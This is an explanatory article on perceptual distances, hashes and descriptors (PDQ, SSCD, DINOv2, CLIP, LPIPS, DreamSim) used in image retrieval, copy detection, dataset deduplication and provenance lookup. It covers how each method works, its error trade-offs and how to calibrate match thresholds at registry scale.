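# Perceptual similarity metrics for image retrieval and copy detection, and their stability under small input changes

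## What perceptual distances are and what they are used for

A perceptual distance is a number computed from two images that should be small when people see the two as alike. Search engines, social networks, copyright monitors and builders of image datasets use these distances mostly to find the stored images that look most like a given one, or to check whether an image is a copy of one already stored. Researchers have developed such distances for decades, first with hand-designed formulas and more recently with neural networks.

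A perceptual distance should rank images by similarity the way people do. For example, nearly everyone would say that a photograph of a red bicycle leaning on a brick wall is most similar to a copy saved with heavier JPEG compression, less similar to a photograph of the same bicycle taken from a step to the left, and least similar to a picture of a bowl of soup.

The obvious thing to try is a pixel-by-pixel comparison. A computer stores a colour image as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), which can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting one list from the other gives a list of differences, δ, and there are two common ways to state its size:

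- the ℓ2 size, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), is the total length of the change over all pixels;
- the ℓ∞ size, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value.

The ℓ2 distance between the bicycle photograph and its recompressed copy is small, because compression changes each value only a little. It is less useful for telling the other two images apart. In the second photograph the spokes and mortar lines fall on different pixels, so its distance can easily be as large as the soup's. Even an exact copy can be far from the original if it is shifted. When a chequerboard of single black and white pixels moves sideways by one pixel, every value flips, which puts the copy at the greatest possible distance, √n. A plain grey rectangle is only half as far from the original. The distance can also be too small. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness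 of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring changes an image's appearance a great deal but produces only a small ℓ2 distance. They attribute this to treating each pixel as independent of its neighbours.

Both sizes are still useful for stating how much an image has changed. A perturbation budget is a cap on one of them. For example, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, test metrics with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and, separately, an ℓ2 budget of 3. The ℓ∞ budget lets every value change by up to four of its 255 steps. If every value in a 224 × 224 image changed that much, the ℓ2 size would be about 6.1, roughly twice the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget would let nine values change from 0 to 1 if the rest stayed the same.

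### Descriptors, hashes and matches

Most current systems compare descriptors. A descriptor, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a model computes from one image, and it is usually far shorter than the list of pixels. *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022) describes a copy detection competition in which one track required entrants to represent each image with 256 numbers. The organisers compared these lists by ℓ2 distance.

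More often engineers compare the directions of two descriptors and ignore their lengths. Writing f(x) for the descriptor of image x, the cosine similarity is

sim(x, y) = f(x)·f(y) / (‖f(x)‖₂ ‖f(y)‖₂),

and the cosine distance is 1 − sim(x, y): 0 for descriptors that point the same way, 1 for descriptors at right angles. Croce and colleagues take the square root of this, because 1 − sim breaks the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route). If u and v are the two descriptors scaled to length 1, then ‖u − v‖₂² = 2 − 2u·v, so √(1 − sim) is the ordinary straight-line distance between them divided by √2. All these versions put images in the same order. The choice starts to matter when somebody wants to prove how far the distance can move.

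A perceptual hash is a short code for an image, usually binary, that should change little when the image changes little. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions at which they differ, so 10110 and 10011 have a distance of 2.

With either representation, a system needs a rule for declaring a match. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard form, in which a query q (the image under check) matches a reference r (a stored image) if the similarity of their representations, f(q) and f(r), is at least τ. When the system uses distance instead, a pair matches if its distance is at or below the match threshold. The full set of stored references is called the registry.

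### Asking people

Researchers evaluate a perceptual distance by how well it agrees with human judgments of similarity. People are poor at giving consistent scores to pairs of images, so researchers ask them for comparisons instead. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, a participant sees a reference and two other images and picks the one closer to the reference. The metric's choice is the image with the smaller distance to the reference, and its 2AFC score is the share of cases in which this choice matches the participant's.

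One of the two dominant datasets is BAPPS, which Zhang and colleagues built from 484,000 human judgments of 64 × 64 pixel patches. They distorted the patches with noise, blur, shifts, compression and typical neural-network artefacts, or took them from the output of real image-processing algorithms. They chose small patches partly so that participants would attend to texture and colour rather than to what the picture shows. They collected five votes for each test example, and a metric scores the share of votes that match its choice, so it gets 0.8 if it chooses the left patch and four of the five people did too. A person scored by the same rule gets p² + (1 − p)² on average, where p is the share voting one way, which comes to 0.68 for a four-to-one split. Over the whole test set, people score 73.9%, plain ℓ2 distance scores 63.2%, and features from three networks trained only to classify photographs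 score between 67.0% and 68.9%. A metric that always chose the majority's answer would beat the human score, although Zhang and colleagues call that score a ceiling.

In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) studied larger differences, such as pose, viewpoint, object shape or the number of items. For their dataset, NIGHTS, they used an image generator to produce 100,000 triplets, each from a single prompt. They then held ten rounds of voting and discarded a triplet as soon as two valid votes disagreed, which left 20,019. On these, PSNR (a rescaled ℓ2 distance) scores 57.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance. SSIM, a widely used hand-written formula that compares local patterns, scores 57.3%. LPIPS, the metric that Zhang and colleagues derived from network features, scores 70.7%, and DreamSim, which Fu and colleagues tuned on the training part of NIGHTS, scores 96.2%. *Multidimensional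 Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) reports a comparison in which DreamSim still leads on NIGHTS, while the best score on BAPPS is 68.8%.

Scores on BAPPS and NIGHTS are not directly comparable, because BAPPS keeps the cases on which people disagree, while NIGHTS dropped about four fifths of its triplets to remove them. The 96.2% on NIGHTS therefore means near-perfect agreement on questions that people find easy.

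2AFC scores have a second limit, which matters more to anyone setting a threshold. They depend only on which of two distances is smaller, so squaring every distance doesn't change them, and neither does doubling all the distances from one reference. A metric can therefore score very well even if a distance of 0.3 means "obviously a copy" for one reference and "vaguely similar" for another.

### Retrieval and copy detection

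In retrieval, a system ranks a collection by closeness to the query. In copy detection, it decides whether the query derives from a particular reference. Douze, Tolias and colleagues (2021) note in *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* that a retrieval system never has to compare scores across queries, but a detector applies one threshold to all queries, so a given score must mean the same thing for each of them.

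Retrieval also has no single right answer. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and nothing in the images settles it. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) showed people three images and asked which was the odd one out in a named aspect, such as colour, lighting or pose. Two people chosen at random agree 67.5% of the time. DreamSim, which has one distance for all purposes, matches a random person's answer 50.5% of the time and LPIPS 46.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Wang and colleagues then trained a model that takes the aspect as a text prompt, and used it to search 1.7 million photographs. The same query returned clearly different neighbours for different prompts. People's choices were also divided when Fu and colleagues asked them to choose among the search results of five metrics. On a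 collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions, DreamSim came first with 36.8% of the choices, and the runner-up had 28.7%.

Copy detection does have a right answer, because it asks about an image's history. Douze and colleagues arrange the possible relations between two images in nested levels:

1. exact duplicates, identical bit for bit;
2. near-exact duplicates, with changes people can hardly see, such as compression;
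3. edited copies, where both images descend from one source through cropping, overlays, collage and the like;
4. different images of the same object;
5. images of the same kind of object.

Copy detection counts only the first three levels as copies. The second photograph of the bicycle is a good search result but a false match for a copy detector, however alike the two pictures look. Some cases are hard to classify. A photograph of a printed picture, for example, shares a source image with the original, but it is also a new photograph of a physical object.

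Test sets for copy detection include many queries that are not copies. DISC21, released by Douze and colleagues, has a million reference images and 100,000 queries, 80,000 of which have no source among the references. According to *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024), another test set, NDEC, has 49,252 queries, of which 24,252 are "hard negatives", images that resemble a reference but are not copies of it.

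### The uses, and what the errors cost

A system can fail by missing a real match or by declaring a false one. Which is worse varies a good deal between uses.

Errors do relatively little harm in reverse image search, such as TinEye or Yandex, where a user submits a picture to find its source. A missed match leaves the source unfound, and a false match adds an irrelevant result to a page the user is already reviewing.

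Errors matter more when a platform acts on matches automatically. The best-known example is PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash from Microsoft that companies across the industry use to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. Douze and colleagues, several of whom worked at Facebook, describe Facebook's own system as of 2021. It computed several hashes and descriptors for each upload and searched for them, billions of times a day, in a registry of hundreds of millions of images that moderators had already acted on. The same technique was used to remove copies of the Christchurch attacker's live stream and attach fact-checks to recirculated pictures. A missed match puts a known abuse image back in circulation, while a false match removes an innocent picture and can link its uploader to a serious crime. Because almost all uploads match nothing, false matches accumulate quickly at this scale, and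 Douze and colleagues conclude that a platform can only act on high-confidence matches, which means accepting some misses. Uploaders can exploit this because they learn at once whether a picture got through and can alter it slightly and try again.

Copyright monitoring works the same way, except that rights holders supply the references. If the system misses an unauthorised copy, the copy stays online and the rights holder loses money or control over the work, while a false match blocks somebody's lawful upload.

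Builders of training datasets use perceptual distances to remove duplicates, which skew the data and make an image generator more likely to memorise the repeated images. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, cut 2.9 billion image–text pairs down to 103.8 million in several stages. Comparing web addresses and a perceptual hash, pHash, removed about 21.6 million duplicates. They then collapsed every pair of images with a cosine similarity above 0.75 under SSCD, a descriptor that Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) designed for content moderation in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. That removed another 5.22 million images, including flipped and cropped copies that pHash cannot reliably catch. A missed duplicate does more harm here than a false match, which discards one distinct picture among a hundred million and hardly matters unless the errors cluster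 on one kind of image.

An auditor can look for pictures that a generator has memorised by comparing its output with the training set. In *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026) flag a pair as a copy when the cosine similarity of their combined descriptor exceeds 0.938, and use a further threshold to separate near-exact copies from copies of style. Missed copies can leave copyright infringement or leaks of private photographs undetected, and false matches can lead an auditor to accuse the model's developer of copying that never took place. Near-exact copies matter most, but they make up only about 25 of the 1,200 pairs in the evaluation set because modern models rarely produce them, so any detection rate for them rests on very few cases.

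Filtering unsafe images by their similarity to known ones is closer to retrieval than to copy detection, since the new image need not be a copy of anything. Croce and colleagues report that ordinary descriptors used this way detect unsafe images with over 90% accuracy when nobody is trying to fool them. As a final check on their dataset, Aubin and colleagues used this method with a small set of unsafe images, inspected the 100 nearest neighbours by hand and found nothing further to remove. A miss exposes viewers, or a model in training, to harmful material, while a false match removes a harmless picture. In their earlier filtering, Aubin and colleagues deleted an image if any one classifier flagged it, so they evidently considered a miss the worse error.

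The most recent of these uses is tracking provenance. C2PA is a technical standard for attaching a signed record of origin and edits, called a manifest, to a media file. A cryptographic binding ties the manifest to the file's exact bytes, so re-encoding, resizing or screenshotting the file strips or invalidates the manifest. The standard therefore also provides for soft bindings, which are identifiers derived from the content itself. Anyone who has a copy without its manifest can use a soft binding to look the manifest up. A soft binding is either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, meaning a hash or descriptor to look up in a registry. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, counted 53 algorithms on the official C2PA list in September 2026, 44 for watermarks and 9 for fingerprints. Unlike watermarks, fingerprints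 work on archives that nobody marked before release.

If the lookup misses, the image still has no history. A false match attaches another image's history to it, so a news photograph might appear with the wrong author and edit record. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tested fingerprints on registries of up to 98,985 images, most of the false matches came from near-copies in a product catalogue.

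## Choosing what to compute from each image

What a system computes from each image largely determines which changes don't affect the distance between images, how much space the registry needs, and how quickly it can be searched. The main options are hashes of an image's coarse pattern of light and dark, descriptors trained to recognise edited copies, general-purpose embeddings, and metrics fitted to human judgments.

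### Hashes built from low frequencies

PDQ is a 256-bit perceptual hash that Facebook (now Meta) uses to find harmful pictures and made public in 2019. It owes a good deal to the older pHash, but Facebook's engineers built it as a separate algorithm, according to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). Two independent versions in the Go programming language, pkg.go.dev's *gopdq* (2026) and another documented on pkg.go.dev, follow the same steps:

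1. Shrink the image to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. Replace each pixel's colour with a single brightness value, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.
3. Smooth the result and reduce it to 64 × 64.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform (DCT) and keep the 16 × 16 block of low-frequency coefficients.
5. Find the median of these 256 coefficients, then write 1 for each coefficient above it and 0 for the rest.

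The DCT rewrites the 64 × 64 image as a sum of wave patterns, some broad and some fine. If p(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y, the coefficient for pattern (u, v) is, up to a constant factor,

C(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x, y) cos(π(2x + 1)u/128) cos(π(2y + 1)v/128).

Larger values of u and v mean finer patterns. JPEG compression mostly damages fine detail, which step 4 discards anyway.

Compression still nudges the remaining coefficients a little. Suppose there were only eight of them:

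| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₅ | c₆ | c₇ | c₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | −3 | 17 | 5 | −22 | 9 | −12 | 2 |
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After compression | 40 | −2 | 18 | 3 | −21 | 8 | −13 | 4 |
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The median is 3.5 in both cases. Every coefficient has moved by 1 or 2, but only c₄ and c₈, which started 1.5 away from the median, have crossed it. c₁ would have to fall by more than 37 to flip the first bit. Half of the bits are always 1, so flips come in pairs. When one coefficient drops below the median, another has to rise above it.

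Real hashes behave much like this. In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), the median compressed copy differs from its original in two of PDQ's 256 bits, and 23% of copies don't differ at all. Randomly paired images differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, which matches the number of heads in 256 coin tosses. PDQ's specification, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, suggests distance thresholds of 30, 20 or less for confident matches. A distance of 30 is about twelve standard deviations below the average for random pairs. However, the coin-toss model underestimates how close random pairs can be. The closest random pair among the compressed images differed in only 64 bits, which coin tosses would almost never produce.

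PDQ's arithmetic explains some of its strengths and weaknesses. Raising the contrast multiplies all the coefficients and their median by the same factor, so no bit changes unless pixels reach pure black or white. Cropping is much worse because each coefficient is a sum over the whole picture, so a crop disturbs all of them at once. Cropped copies in the same study differ from their originals in 83 bits on average. Mirroring turns C(u, v) into (−1)ᵘ C(u, v), which reverses the sign of the half of the coefficients with odd u. Since the median usually lies near zero, about half of the bits flip and the mirrored copy looks like an unrelated image.

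A system can handle mirrored images with little extra computation. The sign changes are predictable, so it can derive the hashes of all eight flips and quarter turns from one transform and search for each. When Kazempourradi and colleagues did this, PDQ ranked the right original first for 62.3% of edited queries, up from 57.9%.

In a nearly blank image, all the coefficients lie close to the median, so noise determines the hash bits. PDQ therefore returns a quality score from 0 to 100 with each hash, and the documentation on pkg.go.dev recommends discarding any hash that scores below 50.

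### Descriptors trained on edited copies

There is no simple formula for a descriptor that stays stable under crops, captions and stickers, so Pizzi and colleagues trained a network on examples of these edits. Their descriptor, SSCD, uses ResNet-50, a standard image network that turns a picture into a grid of features. SSCD reduces the grid to one list by averaging the cube of each feature across the grid and taking the cube root, which gives strong local responses more weight than a plain average. A final linear step turns this list into 512 numbers, which SSCD scales to a vector of length 1.

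The training needs no labels. Each step takes 4,096 images and makes two randomly edited versions of each, 8,192 in all. The edits include crops, flips, colour changes and blur, with occasional rotations, text, emoji and JPEG compression. A small share of the versions blend two images or paste part of one into another, to imitate partial copies. For an unmixed version i and its partner j, the loss is

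ℓᵢⱼ = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/T) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sᵢₖ/T) ],

where s is cosine similarity and T is a constant, 0.05 in SSCD. The loss is small when i is much more similar to its partner than to the other 8,190 versions. The small T makes modest differences count, since a lead of 0.1 in similarity multiplies the ratio of the two exponentials by e², or about 7.4.

This contrastive loss can leave descriptors crowded together in some regions and sparse in others, which makes a single match threshold hard to use. Pizzi and colleagues therefore add an entropy term,

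−(1/N) Σᵢ log minⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₂,

where N is the number of descriptors, zᵢ is the descriptor of version i and the minimum runs over versions of other images. Because of the logarithm, moving the nearest neighbour from 0.02 to 0.01 away costs as much as moving it from 1 to 0.5. The term therefore pushes hardest on descriptors that are nearly touching.

To measure the effect, Pizzi and colleagues used DISC21, the copy detection dataset described earlier. Douze and colleagues assembled it from openly licensed photographs and video frames of paid actors, and swapped the faces in about half of the frames so that models could not find copies by recognizing faces. The AugLy software library edited about 60% of the queries automatically and people edited the rest by hand, according to *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*. The dataset also has a million unlabelled training images.

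The usual score on DISC21 is micro average precision (μAP). It ranks the candidate pairs from all queries in one list by similarity, computes the share of correct pairs from the top of the list down to each true match, and averages those shares, counting a missed match as zero. A method scores 100% only if it ranks every true pair above every false pair, including false pairs from other queries. Douze and colleagues adjusted the difficulty until existing methods scored between 10% and 40%, and they describe the edits as harder than those in ordinary uploads. A μAP of 60% therefore doesn't mean a platform would miss 40% of its copies.

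Adding the entropy term raised μAP from 33.0% to 50.4%, more than any other change to the method. More varied edits brought it to 56.8%, and training on DISC21's own images instead of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, brought it to 61.5%. In a preliminary experiment, the entropy term made the network's features worse for classifying photographs. Pizzi and colleagues explain that a classifier benefits when the descriptors of all bicycle photographs are close together, whereas a copy detector needs those of two different bicycle photographs to be as far apart as those of a bicycle and a bowl of soup. They gave the term a weight of 30. At weights above 40, training became unstable and could produce evenly spread descriptors in which copies were no longer close to each other.

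SSCD has weaknesses that come partly from its training. It largely ignores text, so it is imprecise on images that contain only text. It may mistake two photographs of the same landmark for copies. It also performs poorly when the copied part fills only a small area of a collage, because it describes the whole collage with a single list of numbers.

Lu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection*, work on the collage problem by telling the network which parts of two images correspond. As their software edits a training image, it keeps a table of where each pixel came from. Their network is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small square patches and computes a descriptor for each. If 48% of a query patch's pixels come from one reference patch and 20%, 20% and 12% from three others, those shares become the target for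 that patch. The added loss, CopyNCE, is, up to a constant,

−Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ,

where qⱼ is the target share for reference patch j and pⱼ is the share the network currently assigns to it on the basis of similarity. When training the descriptor, Lu and colleagues cube the targets and rescale them to sum to 1, which raises 48% to about 86% and concentrates the loss on the main source.

The resulting descriptor scores 70.5% μAP on DISC21, compared with 61.5% for SSCD. Tracing pixels adds only 1.6 points of that lead, since the same model without CopyNCE already reaches 68.9%. The lead nearly disappears with score normalisation, which lowers the scores of queries that resemble many images in a background collection. Lu and colleagues' descriptor then scores 72.6% and SSCD 72.5%. Their descriptor still finds more of the copies when 90% of the reported matches have to be correct, with 68.4% compared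 with 63.1% for SSCD.

Tracing helps far more in their second model, a matcher, which takes two images and outputs whether one is a copy of the other. CopyNCE raises its μAP from 70.9% to 83.5%, and higher resolution and several crops per image bring it to 88.7%. The matcher also reaches 72.5% on NDEC, the test set with many lookalikes that are not copies, 8.4 points above the previous best. Lu and colleagues credit its patch-by-patch comparison of the two images. But the part of the network that makes this comparison has to run for every pair, so checking one query against a million references would take a million runs. In practice, a descriptor has to first find a shortlist for the matcher to check.

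### General embeddings

Many engineers skip task-specific training and use cosine similarity to compare embeddings from a general-purpose pretrained network. The best-known choices are OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. CLIP is trained on captioned pictures, and the training moves each picture's embedding towards its own caption's embedding and away from those of other captions. DINOv2 is trained on pictures alone, mainly to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.

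Captions rarely include the details that distinguish a copy from a lookalike. "A red bicycle leaning on a brick wall" describes both photographs of the bicycle from the previous section, so CLIP's training does little to separate them, which is useful for search but not for copy detection.

DINOv2's kind of training, which teaches a network to ignore edits, looks much closer to copy detection, and Douze and colleagues argued in 2021 that such methods were already optimising for it directly. On DISC21, however, SimCLR, the method of this kind that SSCD builds on, scored only 13.1% μAP before Pizzi and colleagues adapted it, and an earlier DINO model scored 32.2%.

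General embeddings rarely confused two photographs of the same object in a test by Kazempourradi and colleagues. The test used a registry of product photographs and 1,000 queries that showed registered products in other photographs. They set each method's threshold so that about 1% of queries with no registered original would match something. The larger of two DINOv2 models then wrongly matched 0.3% of the second photographs, the smaller one matched none, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, matched 0.2%. SSCD, which was trained for copy detection, did worst, at 0.7%.

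The confusion is rare, at least in this catalogue and at a strict threshold. Near-identical tourist photographs of a landmark could well be harder. The strict threshold also rejects correct matches, especially CLIP's. OpenCLIP ranked the right original first for 86% of edited queries and SSCD did so for 93%, but only 40% of OpenCLIP's queries also passed the threshold, compared with 73% of SSCD's. A likely reason is that CLIP places different products of the same kind close together, so only a very high similarity is convincing evidence of a copy.

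The gap between general and specialised descriptors also depends on the test images. On a subset of DISC21, SSCD scores 79.5% μAP and the smaller DINOv2 scores 44.4%. On the product photographs, the scores are 76.3% and 70.3%. Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that DISC21's queries were made with the same editing library used to train the specialised models, and conclude that published DISC21 results overstate the gap on other material.

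### Metrics fitted to human judgment

LPIPS and DreamSim, which did well on the human comparisons described earlier, also start from networks trained for other purposes. LPIPS passes both images through a classification network and collects the features at several layers. At each position it scales the list of features to length 1, subtracts one image's list from the other's, and weights the differences:

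d(x, y) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ(x) − aₗₚ(y))‖₂².

Here aₗₚ(x) is the scaled list of features at layer l and position p, Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In the standard version, only the weights wₗ come from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues also tried to train a function directly on the judgments, but it failed to generalise, even with their large dataset. Most of the metric's agreement with human judgments comes from the existing features. Features from networks trained without labels match those judgments about as well as features from classifiers do, while features from a network with random weights do much worse.

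DreamSim joins the embeddings of three networks, from the DINO and CLIP families, into one long list and compares these lists by cosine distance. Its developers tuned the networks on NIGHTS with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. The loss for a triplet is

max(0, m + d(x, closer) − d(x, further)),

where "closer" is the image that people chose. It reaches zero once the metric puts the chosen image nearer to x than the other one by at least the margin m. The starting network seems to matter little after this kind of tuning. When Croce and colleagues tuned several different networks on NIGHTS with LoRA, all of them reached similar scores on unaltered images.

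Both metrics are good at deciding which of two candidates looks more like a reference, but they are harder to use for searching millions of images. For LPIPS, the obstacle is the size of its features, which a system would have to store to avoid running the network on every reference for every query. With VGG, one of the networks Zhang and colleagues used, a 224 × 224 image yields about 6.1 million numbers over five layers, or 24 megabytes, so a million references would fill 24 terabytes. LPIPS also compares features position by position. This is reasonable for judging a compressed image against its original, but it works poorly for finding a cropped copy, because after a crop or a shift LPIPS subtracts features of different parts of the scene.

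DreamSim produces one compact descriptor per image, so an ordinary index can search it. Its weakness is that it trains only on comparisons between similar images. All three images in a NIGHTS triplet come from the same prompt, and *DiffSim* (2024) adds that the prompts used categories from datasets such as ImageNet and that the generator was Stable Diffusion 2.1. The loss only ranks two variations on a subject by their similarity to the reference. It doesn't push unrelated images apart or make distances comparable across references. In a large registry, almost every comparison is with an unrelated image, and a single distance that is too small can cause a false match. SSCD's training, in contrast, compares every edited image with thousands of others at each step.

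DreamSim can still work well for visual search, where people look through the results. For copy detection, it is sensible to use either metric to reorder a shortlist that another method has found.

### Storage, computing time and search

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested most of these representations on the same product photographs. The last column gives the share of edited queries for which the correct original ranked first among 98,985 references, whether or not it would have passed a threshold.

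| Representation | Stored per image | Time per image | Right original first |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 8 bytes | 5.2 ms (CPU) | 56.3% |
| PDQ | 32 bytes | 31 ms (CPU) | 57.9% |
| DINOv2, small, reduced to 256 bits | 32 bytes | 1.7 ms (GPU) | 83.2% |
| DINOv2, small | 1,536 bytes | 2.0 ms (GPU) | 87.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 2,048 bytes | 1.1 ms (GPU) | 86.4% |
| SSCD | 2,048 bytes | 2.7 ms (GPU) | 92.9% |

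The times are not directly comparable because the hashes ran on a single processor thread, while the networks processed images in batches of 64 on a data-centre graphics card. At these speeds, 100 million images would take about 36 days with PDQ on one thread and about three days with SSCD on one such card. Hashes are still attractive to anyone without graphics cards, because the work is easy to divide among ordinary processors.

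They differ more in storage. For 100 million images, PDQ needs 3.2 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory, and SSCD needs about 205 gigabytes. Short binary codes are also quick to search exhaustively. docs.rs' *Crate yume_pdq*, the documentation for an optimised PDQ program, gives about 20 milliseconds of processor time to hash an image and compare it with 10 million stored codes. Large systems that use the longer descriptors usually rely on approximate search, which examines only the most promising part of the registry and occasionally misses the nearest reference.

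The 256-bit version of DINOv2 is a useful compromise. It multiplies the 384-number descriptor by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the 256 results. Each bit records which side of a random plane through the origin the descriptor lies on, so two descriptors at an angle θ differ in any one bit with probability θ/π. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees and the codes differ in about 37 bits on average. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that this code ranks the right original first far more often than PDQ does at the same size, mainly because it is robust to crops and rotations. The code reduces storage and search time, but the network still has to run once for each image.

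Licences can rule out an otherwise suitable method. DISC21 is available only for non-commercial use, so Kazempourradi and colleagues exclude SSCD's published weights from their recommendations for commercial services. Of the methods they tested that have no such restriction, DINOv2 performed best.

When several options are feasible, the choice depends on which differences the system should ignore. PDQ suits finding recompressed and resized copies in a very large registry, while SSCD is better for copies that people have cropped or decorated. However, SSCD's training also treats recolouring as an edit to ignore, which not every user wants. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that 54 of their 1,000 other photographs of registered products were recoloured or re-mounted versions of the registered photograph itself, and they scored these separately. SSCD matched these to the registered photograph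 in 139 of 216 queries, the smaller DINOv2 in 96 and PDQ in 31. A copyright monitor would probably count those matches as successes, but in a provenance service that treats each version as a separate work, they would attach the wrong history to an image.

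## Setting the match threshold

Whichever representation a system uses, it produces a distance for every pair of images, and someone has to decide how small a distance counts as a match. Suppose a heavily cropped copy of the bicycle photograph lies at a distance of 0.35 from the original, while a second photograph, taken from a step to the left, lies at 0.30. Any threshold that accepts the crop also accepts the second photograph, so the system must either miss a copy or accept a photograph that isn't one.

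A detection rate therefore means little on its own, since a system that declares every pair a match finds 100% of copies. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the smaller DINOv2 model with two thresholds and otherwise identical settings. With the looser threshold, it found 79.3% of edited copies but also matched 16.4% of unregistered images to something in the registry. With the stricter one, those rates fell to 60.4% and 0.4%. Comparing the robustness of two methods requires fixing the false-match rate first, setting each method's threshold to meet it, and then counting how many edited copies still match. This also makes results comparable between methods that use different scores, such as PDQ's distances in bits and SSCD's cosine similarities.

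### How rare a false match has to be

The pair-level false-match rate, p, is the share of comparisons between unrelated images that come out as matches. The query-level rate is the share of unregistered queries that match at least one reference. Users notice the query-level rate, but it grows with the registry, so a figure from a small test can't simply be carried over to a large service. The pair-level rate can, with one multiplication. Each unrelated query goes through N comparisons, one per reference, so it produces Np false matches on average:

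| References (N) | p = 10⁻⁷ | p = 10⁻⁸ | p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 300 million | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |

The chance that an unrelated query has at least one false match is at most Np, the average number of false matches per query, where N is the number of references and p is the false match rate per comparison. This holds even if the comparisons are not independent. To guarantee a query-level rate of at most 1% with ten million references, p has to be at most 0.01/10,000,000, or one in a billion. At a p of 10⁻⁷, a registry of that size would produce one false match per unrelated query on average. If the false matches were independent, about 63% of unrelated queries (1 − 1/e) would have at least one.

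Even a 1% false match rate per upload is far too high for a platform with a billion uploads a day, because it would wrongly match about ten million pictures daily. If the registry holds 100 million images and reviewers can handle 1,000 false matches a day, the probability p of a false match in a single comparison has to be about 10⁻¹⁴.

Rates this low are hard to measure. When n independent comparisons produce no false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce no false matches 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Showing that p is below 10⁻⁹ therefore takes about three billion independent comparisons without a false match. Pairing 30,000 queries with 100,000 references easily produces that many comparisons, but they are far from independent, because each image takes part in thousands of them and one nearly blank picture can match hundreds of others.

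### A calibrated comparison

Kazempourradi and colleagues followed this order in a benchmark published in October 2026. All three work for Original Pictures Technologies, a provenance company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, although other people developed the methods that did best. They tested 35 fingerprinting methods (21 for images, 6 for audio and 8 for video) under 79 transformations (35 for images, 20 for audio and 24 for video).

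The images are product photographs from Amazon Berkeley Objects, a public collection of marketplace listings. Kazempourradi and colleagues started with a registry of 5,000 registered originals and 100,000 photographs of other products, then removed 6,015 of the 100,000 as near-copies, which left 98,985 references. They made the positive queries by editing 2,000 of the registered originals. For the negative queries, they took 2,000 photographs of unregistered products, removed 486 near-copies, and applied the same edits to the rest. Editing the negatives matters because some edits make unrelated pictures more alike. For example, two photographs pasted into the same screenshot template share most of their pixels.

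They then set each method's threshold in four steps:

1. Divide the unregistered photographs into two halves, keeping all the edited versions of a photograph in the same half.
2. Compare every query in the first half with every reference.
3. Choose the threshold at which the intended share of these pairs, such as one in ten million, would count as matches.
4. Apply this threshold to the edited copies, and to the second half of the unregistered photographs as a check.

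A copy counts as detected only if its true original is the closest reference and passes the threshold. Thresholds set for a query-level rate of 1% held up well on the second half, where they produced rates between 0.2% and 1.3%, depending on the method.

The first half supplied 27,684 queries, or about 2.7 billion pairs. That gives about 274 false pairs at a rate of 10⁻⁷, 27 at 10⁻⁸, and fewer than three at 10⁻⁹. Kazempourradi and colleagues report a rate only if it would produce at least five false pairs, so the lowest they report is 10⁻⁸, ten times the rate a registry of ten million images needs. The queries come from only about 770 photographs, each in 36 versions that tend to succeed or fail together, so the researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole photographs with all their versions and recalculating the threshold each time.

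The table gives results for six of the methods. DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B are the smaller and larger DINOv2 models, and the ISC21 winner is the descriptor that won the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge.

| Method | Right original first | Detected at p = 10⁻⁷ | Detected at p = 10⁻⁷, near-copies left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC21 winner | 91.9% | 75.5% | 21.2% |
| SSCD | 92.9% | 71.2% | 21.7% |
| DINOv2-B | 87.2% | 65.0% | 19.9% |
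| DINOv2-S | 87.7% | 61.2% | 19.2% |
| PDQ | 57.9% | 49.5% | 21.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 86.4% | 35.6% | 17.0% |

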